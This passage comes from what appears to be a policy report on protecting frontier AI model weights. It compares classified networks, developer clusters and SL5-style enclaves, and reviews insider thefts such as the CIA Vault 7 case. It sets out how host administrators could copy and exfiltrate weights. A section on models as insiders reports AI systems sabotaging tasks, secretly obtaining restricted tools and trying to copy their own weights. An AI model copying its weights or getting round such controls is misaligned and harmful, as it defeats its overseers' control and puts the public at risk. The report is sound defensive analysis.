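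The Pentagon's own reviewers have thought that too many people hold clearances. After a contractor with a Secret clearance killed 12 people at the Washington Navy Yard in 2013, an independent review proposed cutting the number of positions with access to Secret material by 10 per cent. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Rises to 5.1 Million* reports that a second review also found the cleared population too large, but its reviewers doubted that reducing it would necessarily improve quality control.

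### What a host administrator can do

When an encrypted model starts up, its host reads the files from storage, gets a key from a key-management service, decrypts the weights and copies them into the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. The decrypted weights stay there for as long as the model runs. Administrators manage every stage, so they have several chances to copy the weights.

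The simplest way to steal the weights is to read the files from storage. Disk encryption protects the weights from someone who removes the disk. But once the machine has unlocked the disk, its operating system decrypts files for any account with permission to read them, and an administrator can grant that permission to any account.

Administrators also make copies as part of their ordinary work. Before an update, they often take a snapshot, which records the state of a disk or a virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others), so that they can undo the update if something goes wrong. Someone who attaches the snapshot to a second machine can read the weights there, perhaps under weaker monitoring. Backups serve a similar purpose but last longer. After an agency deletes a model from the live system, an old backup may still contain all the weights, and fewer people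 may be watching it.

Memory is a harder target, but the weights in it are usually already decrypted. An administrator can read a running program's memory with debugging tools, or pause a virtual machine and save its main memory to a file. Getting weights out of the accelerators themselves takes more skill. Confidential computing should block much of this if the host uses it.

Encryption protects the weights from a host administrator only if someone else controls the keys. An administrator who also manages the key service can authorise a second machine to decrypt the weights. Even if someone else manages the keys, the host needs permission to request the key whenever the model starts, so anyone who controls the host may be able to request it too.

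The thief then has to get the copy out of the building. Administrators can often switch on a disabled port or add a portable drive to the list of approved devices. Some of this is routine on an air-gapped network, because updates and new models arrive on drives. People with permission to move files across the gap, whom the Pentagon calls data transfer agents, need exceptions to the usual limits on removable media for their work. An administrator may also be able to edit or switch off a machine's logs, unless the network sends copies to a system that other people run.

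Well-run sites divide these powers, so a storage administrator may see only encrypted files and a key administrator has no files to decrypt. The most dangerous administrator is the one who manages the host's operating system or virtual machine software, because that person can often reach both the files and the keys. Dividing the work also gives more people some privileged access, although fewer of them can complete a theft alone. At small sites, one technician may do several of these jobs.

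### Clearance and need to know

A clearance alone does not entitle anyone to open a particular secret file. According to the Congressional Research Service, the person must also show that they need the information for their job and sign a non-disclosure agreement. A Top Secret clearance does not, for example, entitle an expert on Russian submarines to read about Iranian missiles.

This works fairly well for documents in a safe, because the person with the key can ask why a visitor wants them. On a network, software has to apply the rule. Suppose 40 analysts have permission to open a folder of missile reports. The operating system blocks everyone else, but the technician who maintains it can change the permissions, restore the folder from a backup or read the disk directly. The technician has no need to know about missiles but needs these rights to keep the server running, and the software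 cannot easily distinguish repairs from theft.

The need-to-know rule fits weights even less well. Weights are meant to be loaded by a program, and almost no person needs to read them, so a strict need-to-know list would be nearly empty. Administrators would still have technical access. In practice, the rule protects weights from ordinary users but depends on other controls to restrain the people who run the host.

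The government sets higher eligibility standards for its most sensitive material, which it protects as compartmented information or in special access programmes, so fewer people can qualify. An agency could put weights in such a programme and name everyone allowed access to them. The list would have to include the host's administrators, but it would exclude technicians who maintain other parts of the network.

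People can also get access to classified information without completing or passing the usual vetting. The Congressional Research Service lists several exceptions, including temporary access before an investigation is complete, emergency access for people who are not otherwise eligible, and access that the head of a defence body grants despite problems that would normally rule it out. These exceptions may be rare among host administrators, but an argument that relies on government vetting should not assume that everyone with access has been fully vetted.

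### How people come to run these networks

The armed forces rely heavily on enlisted specialists to keep their networks running. A recruit in their late teens can enter a computer speciality, and the service sponsors the background investigation if the job requires a clearance. After some months of technical training, the recruit joins a unit and receives whatever access rights its systems require. These rights depend little on rank, so a junior technician may be able to reset the password of a general who has only an ordinary user account.

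Most National Guard members serve part-time, but some units process intelligence for national missions, so their bases need Top Secret connections and technicians on site. Jack Teixeira, who leaked intelligence documents online, was one of those technicians.

Contractors are usually there because an agency has paid a company to run part of a network. The company first needs a facility clearance, its own permission to do classified work. According to *Security Clearance Guide 2026*, a recruiter's handbook (Jones, 2026), this typically takes 6 to 18 months, and the company must have a government sponsor, appoint a security officer and pass a review of foreign ownership. The employees who handle secrets then need their own clearances. Other agencies must generally accept an existing clearance, so a cleared administrator can change employers or networks without starting the process again. Edward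 Snowden was working for contractors when he took files from the NSA. The cloud companies' cleared staff, who run the classified regions that now host some models, are also contractors.

Critics are concerned about how agencies decide the number of administrator posts. A network with more sites, shifts and support contracts needs more administrators, and agencies don't recalculate that number when they add a valuable new file. This concern doesn't imply that enlisted staff or contractors are less loyal than engineers at an AI company.

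### The stolen personnel files

The theft of records from the Office of Personnel Management, disclosed in 2015, may help a spy service choose which of these people to approach. The thieves took data on applicants and their spouses and partners, and about 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

The files are useful because clearance investigators ask about the things a blackmailer would want to know. Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, made this point in the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, citing examples such as gambling debts and past romantic relationships. He attributed the theft to Chinese state hackers. A spy service could search public job profiles for administrators who mention a clearance, match the names to the stolen files, and focus on those with debts or vulnerable relatives abroad. Fingerprints could help the service identify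 someone travelling under another name.

Missing records can also help identify intelligence officers. Ladish said that the CIA kept its files in a different database, so Chinese officials could look for supposed diplomats who should have had clearance records but didn't. He said the United States had to withdraw officers from several countries as a result. His account is second-hand, but the method is simple enough to be plausible.

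The stolen files are probably becoming less useful for finding today's administrators. A 22-year-old technician in 2026 was 11 when the theft was disclosed and will not have a clearance application in them. Senior administrators and long-serving contractors are more likely to be there, and their fingerprints have not changed. The theft also exposed people who have since left government for private companies, and some of them presumably now work for AI developers, so it weakens the case for classified networks without giving company clusters a clear advantage.

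### Models as insiders

Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, argue that the government should also treat the AI models on these networks as possible insiders. Their memorandum comes mainly from Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. An official definition of insider risk requires only authorised access and the possibility of harm, whether deliberate or not, and models at IL6 and IL7 can meet both conditions. In research settings, models have sabotaged tasks, secretly obtained access to restricted tools and tried to copy their own weights elsewhere. Pistillo and colleagues note that most official insider frameworks, though not all, refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing programmes "may not naturally cover" AI models. They recommend testing models under the conditions agencies will use them in, monitoring them continuously,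 and adding controls that prevent harm even if testing and monitoring fail. They acknowledge that bad behaviour in an artificial test does not prove a model will behave the same way in real use. For weight theft, the gap in the rules matters most if a model has administrative tools on its own host. The model would still need a connection or a person with a drive to get the weights across an air gap. Developers face a similar problem when they give models access to their own clusters.

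### Guarding a model that somebody else built

An agency's most valuable files are usually its own, such as informants' names, war plans and weapon designs. A commercial model is a tool it has bought and may replace within months, as the Pentagon has been doing with Claude. If someone copies the weights, the agency can keep using them, while the developer loses some of its lead over rivals and the public bears much of the risk of misuse. Nevo argues that companies underinvest in security because they bear only part of the harm. That argument therefore also applies to a government host, perhaps more strongly.

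A host may also know less than the developer about the weights it is guarding. A developer should know which programs normally read the weights and when, and can set an alarm for anything else. A second copy of the weights might look like an ordinary backup to an administrator who looks after hundreds of large files. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish said that AI companies understand their systems best and that most of the best defensive engineers work at technology companies. He also thought the government had a poor record in defence, since hackers had got into both the NSA and the FBI. He still wanted heavy government involvement, because he thought the government had better attackers to test the defences and better ways of screening staff.

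This risk is partly offset because a classified host also holds government secrets, so its owner already has strong reasons to control the administrators. A measure that stops them from copying war plans may also stop them from copying weights. The agency has even more reason to protect the weights if the model is trained further on the agency's data, because the weights might then reveal something about that data. Pistillo and colleagues cite reports that developers have used Pentagon data for such training. However, controls designed to catch people opening documents they shouldn't could miss a technician who makes a routine copy of a file that nobody ever opens.

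### Why the total is the wrong number, and why it still matters a little

Most clearance holders have no direct access to a machine that stores frontier weights. Of the Pentagon's 5.5 million people eligible for access to classified information, more than three million currently have none. Most of the others are users of classified systems, who might be able to prompt a model but have no administrative rights on the machine that runs it. Even enlisted network technicians can reach the weights only if their unit manages the machines that hold them. Venado's administrators work for a laboratory, and those in a cloud company's classified region work for a vendor. The people who could copy a model using only their normal rights probably number in the dozens or hundreds at a given site, though that is a guess.

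This reply answers the simplest form of the objection, that millions of people would have a chance to steal the weights. It also weakens comparisons between the whole cleared workforce and an AI company's staff, because many of the company's employees cannot copy weights either. A fair comparison would count the people with privileged access on each side.

Ordinary users also pose a risk, though a smaller one. They start inside the air gap, so they can attack flaws in the host's software that a hacker abroad cannot reach, and a user who succeeds may gain an administrator's rights. This takes skill, and monitoring may catch the attempt, but a spy service has more people to recruit or deceive into running its code on a network with a hundred thousand users than on one with fifty.

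A large workforce also makes vetting harder. In Defense One's *Federal background-check overhaul is finally on track, DSCA says* (2025), an official said that roughly four million clearance holders were enrolled in continuous vetting, the automated checks that follow a clearance. Investigators must then follow up on the more serious alerts, and the number awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). In that report, the government rated its own progress on managing personnel risk as "Poor", partly because improvements to continuous vetting were late. An alert about a host administrator could wait in the same queue as thousands about people without server access. Agencies could prioritize alerts about these administrators, but they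 would first need to identify them.

The operator of a classified network can reduce most of these risks without moving the weights back to the developer. It can let only a few administrators log in to the model's host and keep their duties separate from running the rest of the network. Users could still send prompts through a narrow connection, but clearance for the network would no longer bring them close to the weights.

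## The case for small purpose-built enclaves, whoever owns them

A third group thinks that who owns the machines matters less than how many people and programs can access the weights. An administrator who can copy the files is dangerous in both a weapons laboratory and a company data centre. This group proposes keeping the weights in an enclave, a small isolated part of a network with its own, stricter access rules. A developer could build one on its own site, or an agency could do so inside a classified network.

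The most detailed design is *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which the SL5 Task Force released as a first draft (version 0.1) in March 2026. The Task Force is a non-profit that started in March 2025 and wants AI developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level. It thanks the heads of security at OpenAI and several other companies, and a former NSA cybersecurity director, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the document. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and vetted staff, and leaves much else to later versions.

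The Task Force mainly has in mind a developer that has nearly automated its own AI research. It expects such a company's best model to be worth more for internal research than for sales to customers, so the company could cut the model off from the public and still keep most of its value. That makes strict isolation far easier, but the design suits a model sold over the internet much less well. In the talk *Security*, the Task Force's co-leader, Thiergart (2025), listed as an open question whether a model at SL5 could still answer prompts at all. Under the 2026 draft it can, but only for people on the isolated network.

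### An isolated network with smaller ones inside it

The outer layer of the design, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. Researchers do most of their work there. It can join several sites, such as a data centre and an office in San Francisco, over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

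The weight enclaves are inside this network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* limits them to systems that need direct access to the weights, which are those that train, run or retrain the model or examine its inner workings. Each enclave must fit in one building, and a developer may not connect two enclaves directly. Any file too large for an enclave's outbound limit must leave on an encrypted drive.

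A researcher on the outer network sends a prompt into the enclave and gets an answer. If the answer is a program for an experiment, the program runs outside the enclave, on a confined machine with few privileges. This lets people try code that nobody has fully reviewed without running it next to the weights. A malicious program on the outer network could still spoil an experiment or copy research secrets, but it would have to break into the enclave to reach the weights.

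### A physical limit on outbound data

Hardware at the enclave's edge limits how fast data can leave. An air gap already forces a remote thief to use slow hidden channels, and the limit makes the official connection slow as well. Even a thief who controlled every computer in the enclave could not send the weights out any faster, so the limit is useful even if monitoring misses the theft.

The draft standard gives no figure for the cap, and the Task Force lists the right threshold as an open question. The table shows the results of three possible caps for the 2-terabyte model from the earlier example and for the same model shrunk to half a terabyte.

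| Cap on outbound data | Equivalent in text | Time to leak 2 TB | Time to leak 0.5 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 kilobytes per second | 16,000 tokens per second | 1 year | 3 months |
| 6.3 kilobytes per second | 1,600 tokens per second | 10 years | 2.5 years |
| 1.6 kilobytes per second | 400 tokens per second | 40 years | 10 years |

If the model writes 50 tokens per second for each user, the tightest of these caps would let only eight people or programs receive answers at once. The Task Force suggests reducing what leaves the enclave by removing the model's long chains of reasoning, combining many results into one, or sending out only a plan for an experiment and letting a weaker model on the outer network carry it out. If reasoning made up nine tenths of the output, removing it would raise the number of simultaneous users from eight to 80. That might be enough for a small research team,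 but a classified network with a hundred thousand users would probably need a much looser cap, which would protect the weights less.

The cap also works only if the model is much larger than the output its users need, and the Task Force says that other controls are necessary where this is false. Even under the tightest cap, a thief could take out a 20-gigabyte model in under five months. A thief inside two enclaves that hold the same model could take half from each and finish in half the time. The cap also does not cover the encrypted drives that people have to carry in and out for large transfers, so those depend on the staff rules.

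### Signed code and chips that keep out their own host

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* allows only programs on an approved list to run in a weight enclave. People must test each program and then digitally sign it, which lets a machine check that nobody has altered it since. The standard also bans interactive coding in the enclave, so an administrator could not write and run a short script there to copy the weights. The people who approve and sign programs would have a lot of power, because a program that leaks weights would run normally once they had signed it.

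The draft also calls for a strict form of confidential computing to stop the host administrator from reading the weights. Only the accelerator would hold the key, and before decrypting anything it would block the host computer from accessing its memory. An administrator who copied the encrypted files or took a snapshot of the host would not get a runnable copy of the model.

Current chips do not fully manage this. The Task Force writes that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the main processor to isolate their memory and check their code, and that commercial security designs do not cover physical attacks on the hardware. Another unsolved problem is what the draft calls a composition attack, in which someone combines many small, individually approved operations to copy the weights. Possible remedies include chips that accept operations only in an approved order, and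 larger bundles of operations that reviewers have checked as a whole. Chip makers must add most of these features before they finish a design, so developers need to request them years in advance.

Other specialists also treat this hardware as unfinished. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society what the field most needed. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which still needs to be designed, ranked eighth.

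Better chips would also move some trust from the host administrator to the manufacturer. Under the draft, an accelerator accepts only firmware (its built-in software) signed by the manufacturer. Anyone who stole the manufacturer's signing key or altered the chips in the factory could get around the other protections.

### Five tiers of staff

The draft standard assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the employee comes to the weights and the systems that protect them. People at SenL-1 have ordinary company access, and those at SenL-5 are the custodians of the weights. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's clearance questionnaire. The company repeats its checks every 18 months for SenL-1 and every 13 months for SenL-5.

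| Tier | Checks | What the person agrees to |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Periodic criminal record checks and account audits | Secrecy and monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Closer monitoring | Also to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and their referees | Also to give notice of travel and to follow the two-person rule |
| SenL-5 | Same interviews, with intensive monitoring of work on protected systems | Also to follow special rules for custodians and accept restrictions after leaving |

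The two-person rule applies to sensitive operations on the weights or the keys that protect them. At least one of the two must be a SenL-5 custodian. Software can enforce the two-person rule by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. How much the rule reduces theft depends on how often two people would conspire.

A similar rule covers the building. The network's equipment sits in hardened areas that the draft calls Red Zones, where two authorised people must be present at all times. A custodian must constantly escort anyone below SenL-5, including SenL-4 staff and visiting suppliers, and the company must log what they do. This addresses a common weakness of large networks, where a repair technician may be able to spend an hour alone with a server.

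However, the escort rule conflicts with the aim of having few custodians. The draft puts every place from which people can use the SL5 Network, including remote offices, inside a Red Zone. Read literally, this means an ordinary researcher would need either SenL-5 status, the top tier, or an escort all day. The company would then have to give many researchers SenL-5 status or employ many escorts, who would also need it. *Personnel Screening*, a revised SL5 Task Force rule on vetting, refers more narrowly to people with unescorted access to weight enclaves. That would make a small custodian group more practical if the escort rule were narrowed in the same way.

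### What the design takes from classified networks

The SL5 design borrows heavily from government practice. The Task Force intends the complete standard to build on the Pentagon's IL6 rules for Secret data. *SL5 Control Catalog* describes IL6 as four stacked sets of requirements based on a federal catalogue of security measures, and says SL5 starts from IL6 but selects controls differently and adds new ones. The rooms follow the ICD 705 rules, with TEMPEST protection.

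IL6 accreditation alone does not meet the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, because several of the draft's requirements are specific to weights. For example, it requires an enclave in a single building, a cap on outbound data matched to the size of the model, and accelerators that exclude their own host. The draft also makes some of the rules it borrows stricter. Standard rules for compartmented rooms require hardened, alarmed conduit only for cables that carry unencrypted data, while the draft requires it for all traffic between a weight enclave and the world beyond the Red Zone. The racks that hold the model need their own shielding, in addition to any in the walls, and it must cut the power of escaping radio signals by a factor of ten billion.

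An agency could add all of this to a classified network, though the Pentagon has not said whether any of its model hosts has something similar.

In other respects, a private enclave would be weaker than a government one. Government bodies and their contractors can use NSA-certified encryption devices, which the Task Force considers a higher standard than the commercial devices in its draft. A company's own security chief would approve the building, and the Task Force lists as an open question whether such self-certification gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation.

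Vetting is the most serious gap. The Task Force calls its five tiers the "strongest feasible private-sector approximation of government clearance programs". Private investigators cannot legally consult the intelligence files that clearance investigators can. The first of the draft's main open questions is whether private vetting can be good enough for SL5, or whether the government must take part through classified contracts, shared information or new legal powers. *Personnel Screening* offers companies two routes, the tier system and a formal government partnership, and says the partnership gives "the strongest assurance".

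Even the most detailed design for such an enclave therefore does not fully support the claim that ownership does not matter. The government has vetting powers and certified equipment that companies lack, but it could share these without taking custody of the weights. If an enclave had 30 custodians, agencies could investigate those 30 people thoroughly and leave the machines with the developer. An agency with its own enclave could investigate its host administrators just as thoroughly, when they would otherwise be a few among millions of cleared people.

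### Fewer copies and fewer people

RAND had already recommended a simpler version of the same idea in 2024. Its urgent priorities for AI companies included moving all copies of the weights onto a few monitored, access-controlled systems and authorising fewer people to use the weights. Neither step requires a new chip or a shielded building.

Each extra copy brings its own administrators, backups and maintenance visits, so the two recommendations support each other. Following them also leaves defenders with fewer places to watch. Developers still had work to do to follow this advice in May 2025, when Thiergart said that weights sometimes sat on researchers' own computers, including laptops. A government host can follow it too. An agency with users at six sites could run the model at one and let the other five send prompts, although the links between the sites would then need strong protection.

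How much RAND's two steps improve security depends on how far a company takes them. A developer that cuts its authorised staff from 500 to 100 has followed the advice but may still be far below SL5. The SL5 draft is much more demanding because its measures are also meant to make theft difficult for administrators who are not on the authorised list.

### Government standards without government custody

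Congress has taken a step towards setting security rules for weights that stay in company hands. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys and then impose it on contractors. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), explicitly covers model weights and applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host these systems for the department. The framework must also address insider risk in the department's own workforce.

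The strictest tier has to give protection "similar to" that of national security systems, the legal category that includes classified networks. Contractors could therefore have to provide nearly the security of a classified network on their own premises. Congress did not ask for weight enclaves or outbound caps, though the Pentagon could choose to include them. Congress also told the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of any new rule against how much it would slow AI development, which gives companies an argument against the most expensive measures.

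The law probably would not cover the models that most concern the Task Force, because it applies to AI that the Pentagon acquires, and a developer might keep its best research model entirely for internal use.

Progress so far looks slow. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC For AI?* (2026) points out that the section sets no deadline for the framework. It required only a status update to Congress by 16 June 2026, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a framework since. Congress wanted the framework to extend the department's existing rules, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). According to the DoD CIO, the office in charge of the Pentagon's information systems, companies need the right CMMC level to win contracts that involve certain sensitive but unclassified information. CMMC began with a provision in the 2020 act and took more than five years to come into effect.

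That route has since become less certain. The Pentagon suspended the second phase of CMMC on 13 July 2026, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*. According to a client note from the law firm McDermott (2026), a Pentagon task force has 60 days to recommend a replacement that puts speed first and drops unnecessarily burdensome compliance work. A lighter general programme could still include a strict tier for frontier weights, but it would be unlikely to have rules as demanding as the SL5 draft.

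Section 6601 of the same act also directs the head of the NSA to write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). On 29 September 2026, two senators introduced S. 5601, a bill aimed at the Pentagon's largest AI suppliers. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) explains that the bill would make them report how they vet staff, control access and prevent the theft of weights, and recertify that information at least every 90 days. They would also have to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours about anything that posed an acute national security risk. The bill, still only a proposal, would give the Pentagon a clearer picture of developers' clusters, but it mainly requires companies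 to report their security measures, which could be weak.

### No working example yet

The main weakness of the case for enclaves is that nobody is known to be operating one that meets the SL5 draft. Critics can examine the records of classified networks and developers' clusters, but the enclave is still mostly a design. A comparison will favour the enclave if it sets a real network, with its exceptions and tired staff, against a design that everyone is assumed to follow perfectly.

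The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. MATS, a research training programme that lists Thiergart among its mentors, says that her team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with AI developers. Such prototypes could show whether the equipment works and how much it frustrates researchers, but less about whether a custodian would accept a bribe after three years in the job.

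The enclaves may come too late for their purpose. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* cites OpenAI's expectation of having automated researchers by 2028, and the SL5 Task Force designed the enclave for a developer close to that point. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, SL5 will probably not exist before AI research reaches that stage. For the next two years or so, the practical choice is between existing networks, with whatever parts of the design their owners can add. Owners can reduce the number of copies of the weights, separate duties and adopt two-person rules now, but shielded buildings and new accelerators will take longer.

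Research would also slow down. A team would have to test and sign its code before trying out a change on the model inside the enclave. Training one model across several sites might become impossible, because the sites exchange far more data than an outbound cap would allow. The Task Force suggests carrying updates between buildings on drives once a day, but calls the idea speculative. A developer that fears its rivals will be reluctant to accept such delays, especially if its rivals don't accept them too.

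Thiergart raised related objections to copying government methods wholesale. Her points about slow clearances and the industry's reliance on foreign staff resemble some in Harris and Harris's report. She also said that the usual strict separation of information would reduce productivity too much, and that engineers would not move to a data centre in the desert. The 2026 draft addresses some of these objections with its own vetting tiers and a provision for remote offices, but private vetting is weaker than government vetting, and each remote office adds more rooms to guard.

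A small group of custodians would also concentrate trust. Cutting the number of people who could take the weights from 300 to 12 makes it far easier to vet and watch them all, but it also gives a foreign intelligence service a much shorter list of people to bribe or threaten, and makes each of them a more valuable target. The two-person rule helps, but two custodians who work together every day may become friends or stop checking each other's work. The federal guidance reproduced in the draft standard suggests rotating these duties to make collusion harder. Rotation works better with a larger group, so a company that wants effective rotation, cover for illness and enough escorts will need more custodians than the minimum needed to run the machines.

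## What insiders have taken from classified networks

Classified networks, unlike enclaves, have decades of history, and some of their failures are public. In most known cases people took documents, so these cases are only limited evidence about theft of weights. The closest cases involve hacking tools, which, like weights, are valuable software that a thief can copy and use. The table lists the main cases, with the approximate time between the first known theft and its discovery.

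| Person and post | Access | What they took | Time before discovery | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joshua Schulte, CIA programmer | Administrator on an isolated Top Secret network | Hacking tools, 180 gigabytes or more | 10½ months | WikiLeaks published some of them |
| Harold Martin, contractor at several agencies | Top Secret and compartmented systems | Paper and digital files | Up to two decades | A security company's tip |
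| Nghia Pho, NSA employee | Highly classified material | "Massive troves" of it | About five years | Not officially disclosed |
| Unknown source of the Shadow Brokers' files | Unknown | NSA hacking tools | Perhaps three years | The group posted them online |
| Peter Williams, head of a defence contractor's hacking unit | Full access to the unit's secure network | At least eight components of hacking tools | About 2½ years | The company learned that a broker had one |
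| Chelsea Manning, Army analyst | Secret network | More than 700,000 files | About five months | An online acquaintance told the authorities |
| Edward Snowden, NSA contractor | Administrator's rights | 1.5 million documents, by a House committee's estimate | Just under a year | Newspapers published some of them |
| Jack Teixeira, Air National Guard technician | Top Secret network | Hundreds of documents | More than a year | Copies spread online |
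| Mariam Thompson, military linguist on contract | Secret network | Files on eight human sources | Under two months | Audit logs showed unusual searches |
| Nathan Laatsch, Defense Intelligence Agency technician (charged in 2025) | Top Secret material | Handwritten copies of secret information | The FBI was watching the handover | A tip that someone had offered secrets to a foreign government |

### The CIA's isolated network

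On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing material about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. Programmers in the Engineering Development Group wrote the tools to break into the computers of foreign governments and terrorists. They worked on their own network, called DevLAN. A jury later convicted Joshua Schulte, a former programmer in the group, of stealing the material.

One of his colleagues, Jeremy Weber, described the network under oath in *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2020), a trial transcript from the federal court in Manhattan. A fence and guards with military-grade weapons protected the office. Staff entered through full-height turnstiles that required a badge and a private code, then badged into the vaults where they worked. They had to leave their phones outside. DevLAN was a Top Secret network with no connection to the internet or to any unclassified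 network. Two CIA offices overseas could reach it over encrypted lines, but these were so slow that a file of a few megabytes could take hours to transfer.

DevLAN therefore had most of the barriers that make classified networks attractive places to keep weights. It was also small, with about 100 users according to Weber.

The weakness was in how the group divided administrative work. A separate branch ran the network as a whole, but programmers administered the commercial software that held their code and documentation. In 2015 and 2016 the administrators were Weber and Schulte. Weber said that administrators had "the keys to the kingdom" for the services they controlled, because they could decide who had access to what. Schulte could see everything that WikiLeaks later obtained, which most of the group could not.

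He also knew a lot about getting data across an air gap. He was the main developer of Brutal Kangaroo, a set of tools for collecting files from isolated networks using thumb drives. His branch specialised in operations where someone could physically reach the target's computer, often to plug in a drive.

The Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* gives the prosecution's account of the theft. Managers moved Schulte to another branch in March 2016 after a dispute with a colleague. In April he used his administrator rights to restore his own control of a project he had left. Weber saw the change in the logs and reported it, and managers removed the programmers' administrator rights. But Schulte had secretly kept an administrator session open. On 20 April, after his colleagues had gone home, he used it to get back in, copied backups containing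 the whole archive of tools, restored the network to its previous state and deleted hundreds of log files. He then sent the stolen files to WikiLeaks from his home computer.

The CIA caught Schulte in a small abuse of his access rights within days but missed the theft that followed, even though it already regarded him as a problem. The trial exhibits include recordings of interviews with him on 8 April and 19 July 2016, and a warning letter from June. The agency discovered the theft only when WikiLeaks published the material, 321 days after he took it.

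Schulte's first jury could not agree on the main charges, and a second convicted him in July 2022, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. A judge later threw out an obstruction charge but upheld most of the conviction, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). In February 2024 Schulte received a 40-year sentence, which also covers offenses involving images of child sexual abuse. Inner City Press reported that his appeal was still pending in July 2025.

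Schulte denies the theft. According to emptywheel's *Judge Crotty Should Let Joshua Schulte Test His Theory of Defense Forensically* (2019), his defence was that more people could reach the backups than the government claimed, and that a second set at another site was easier to steal from. The writer has little faith in Schulte and calls some of his other claims lies. Who was right matters less for the security of weights than one might expect, because on both accounts somebody stole backups of a Top Secret archive, and if the defence was right, even more people were in a position to do it.

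### What the CIA's own review found

A CIA task force reviewed the loss and finished its report in October 2017. *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, explains that prosecutors used the report as evidence and that Wyden obtained a redacted excerpt from the Justice Department. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls the theft the largest data loss in the agency's history. It says that DevLAN users shared administrator-level passwords, that there were no effective controls on removable media, and that old data stayed available to users indefinitely. It also says that most of the sensitive tools were not compartmented, so the network did little to separate one team's work from another's.

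No one monitored what individual users did on DevLAN either, although national standards had required this since 2012. DevLAN was nevertheless an accredited Top Secret network in 2016, and the task force found that it complied with every CIA requirement in force at the time.

The task force traced the problem to a division between the CIA's main office network, which the agency had secured fairly early, and "mission systems", which operational units ran for themselves. Mission systems had fallen outside the control of the central IT staff, and their owners could largely decide how to police themselves. The agency's security reviews of privileged users concentrated on administrators of the main network and did not cover people with similar powers on mission systems, including the group's programmers. The reviews therefore did not cover Schulte, who could copy the entire archive.

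A model host could easily end up in a similar position. If a research or operations unit runs a model on its own accelerators because the central IT department is too slow, it has built something like a mission system.

The task force also wrote that the agency had failed to coordinate its response to warning signs about people with access. Medical staff, personnel managers, security officers and counterintelligence staff did not always share what they knew. No single officer had the power to ensure that every system was secure. The agency had been slow to extend monitoring, partly because of the cost and partly because its own staff resisted. Harris and Harris heard something similar about AI developers.

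### How much left the building

The task force estimated that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. It could not narrow the range because the network kept too few records of what people copied.

The lower estimate looks more plausible because the Justice Department places the theft on a single evening. A portable hard disk of the time wrote very roughly 100 megabytes a second, so copying 180 gigabytes would have taken half an hour, and copying 34 terabytes almost four days. At the same speed, the 2-terabyte model used as an example earlier would take about five and a half hours, and the half-terabyte version about 83 minutes. Even the lower estimate is about a third of the size of the smaller model, and an evening alone with the machines would probably have been long enough to copy that whole model.

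The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have DevLAN's "Gold" folder, which held the final versions of all the finished tools and their code. WikiLeaks claimed to have published only a small part of what it had. But the folder was better protected than the rest of the archive, and WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools even though the folder held newer ones that were easier to use. The task force also thought that the folder's size, several terabytes, had made it harder to export.

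This is probably the closest public test of whether a classified network would protect frontier weights from a disloyal administrator. Two collections were on the same isolated network, and the larger, better guarded one was apparently not taken. That supports the case for enclaves, but it is only one example, and the task force inferred that the larger collection was safe mainly because WikiLeaks had not published its contents. Portable drives are also much faster now, so several terabytes would be easier to copy than in 2016.

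The report recommends something like an enclave for the agency's most dangerous software. Hacking tools and knowledge of undisclosed software flaws would get special protection, with the tools, the knowledge and the people separated and strict need-to-know rules for each.

People disagree about how much harm the theft did. The Justice Department put the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. Weber called the effect on his group "crippling", because it had to stop work for a long time, review operations under way and rebuild many tools. But Axios' *Ex-CIA hacker who leaked secrets to WikiLeaks gets 40 years in prison* (2024) calls the leaks largely inconsequential, since most were manuals for old tools. Newsday reported that the judge thought the damage was massive but said its full extent would probably never be known. Some of this disagreement arises because Axios was describing what the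 public could read, while the CIA had to assume that WikiLeaks, and perhaps others, had more.

### The NSA's losses

Harold Martin admitted taking secret paper and digital files from the late 1990s until August 2016, and he kept them in his house and car. According to the Justice Department's *Former Government Contractor Sentenced to Nine Years in Federal Prison*, he worked for at least seven companies between 1993 and 2016, which placed him at several government agencies. He held clearances up to Top Secret with access to compartmented information.

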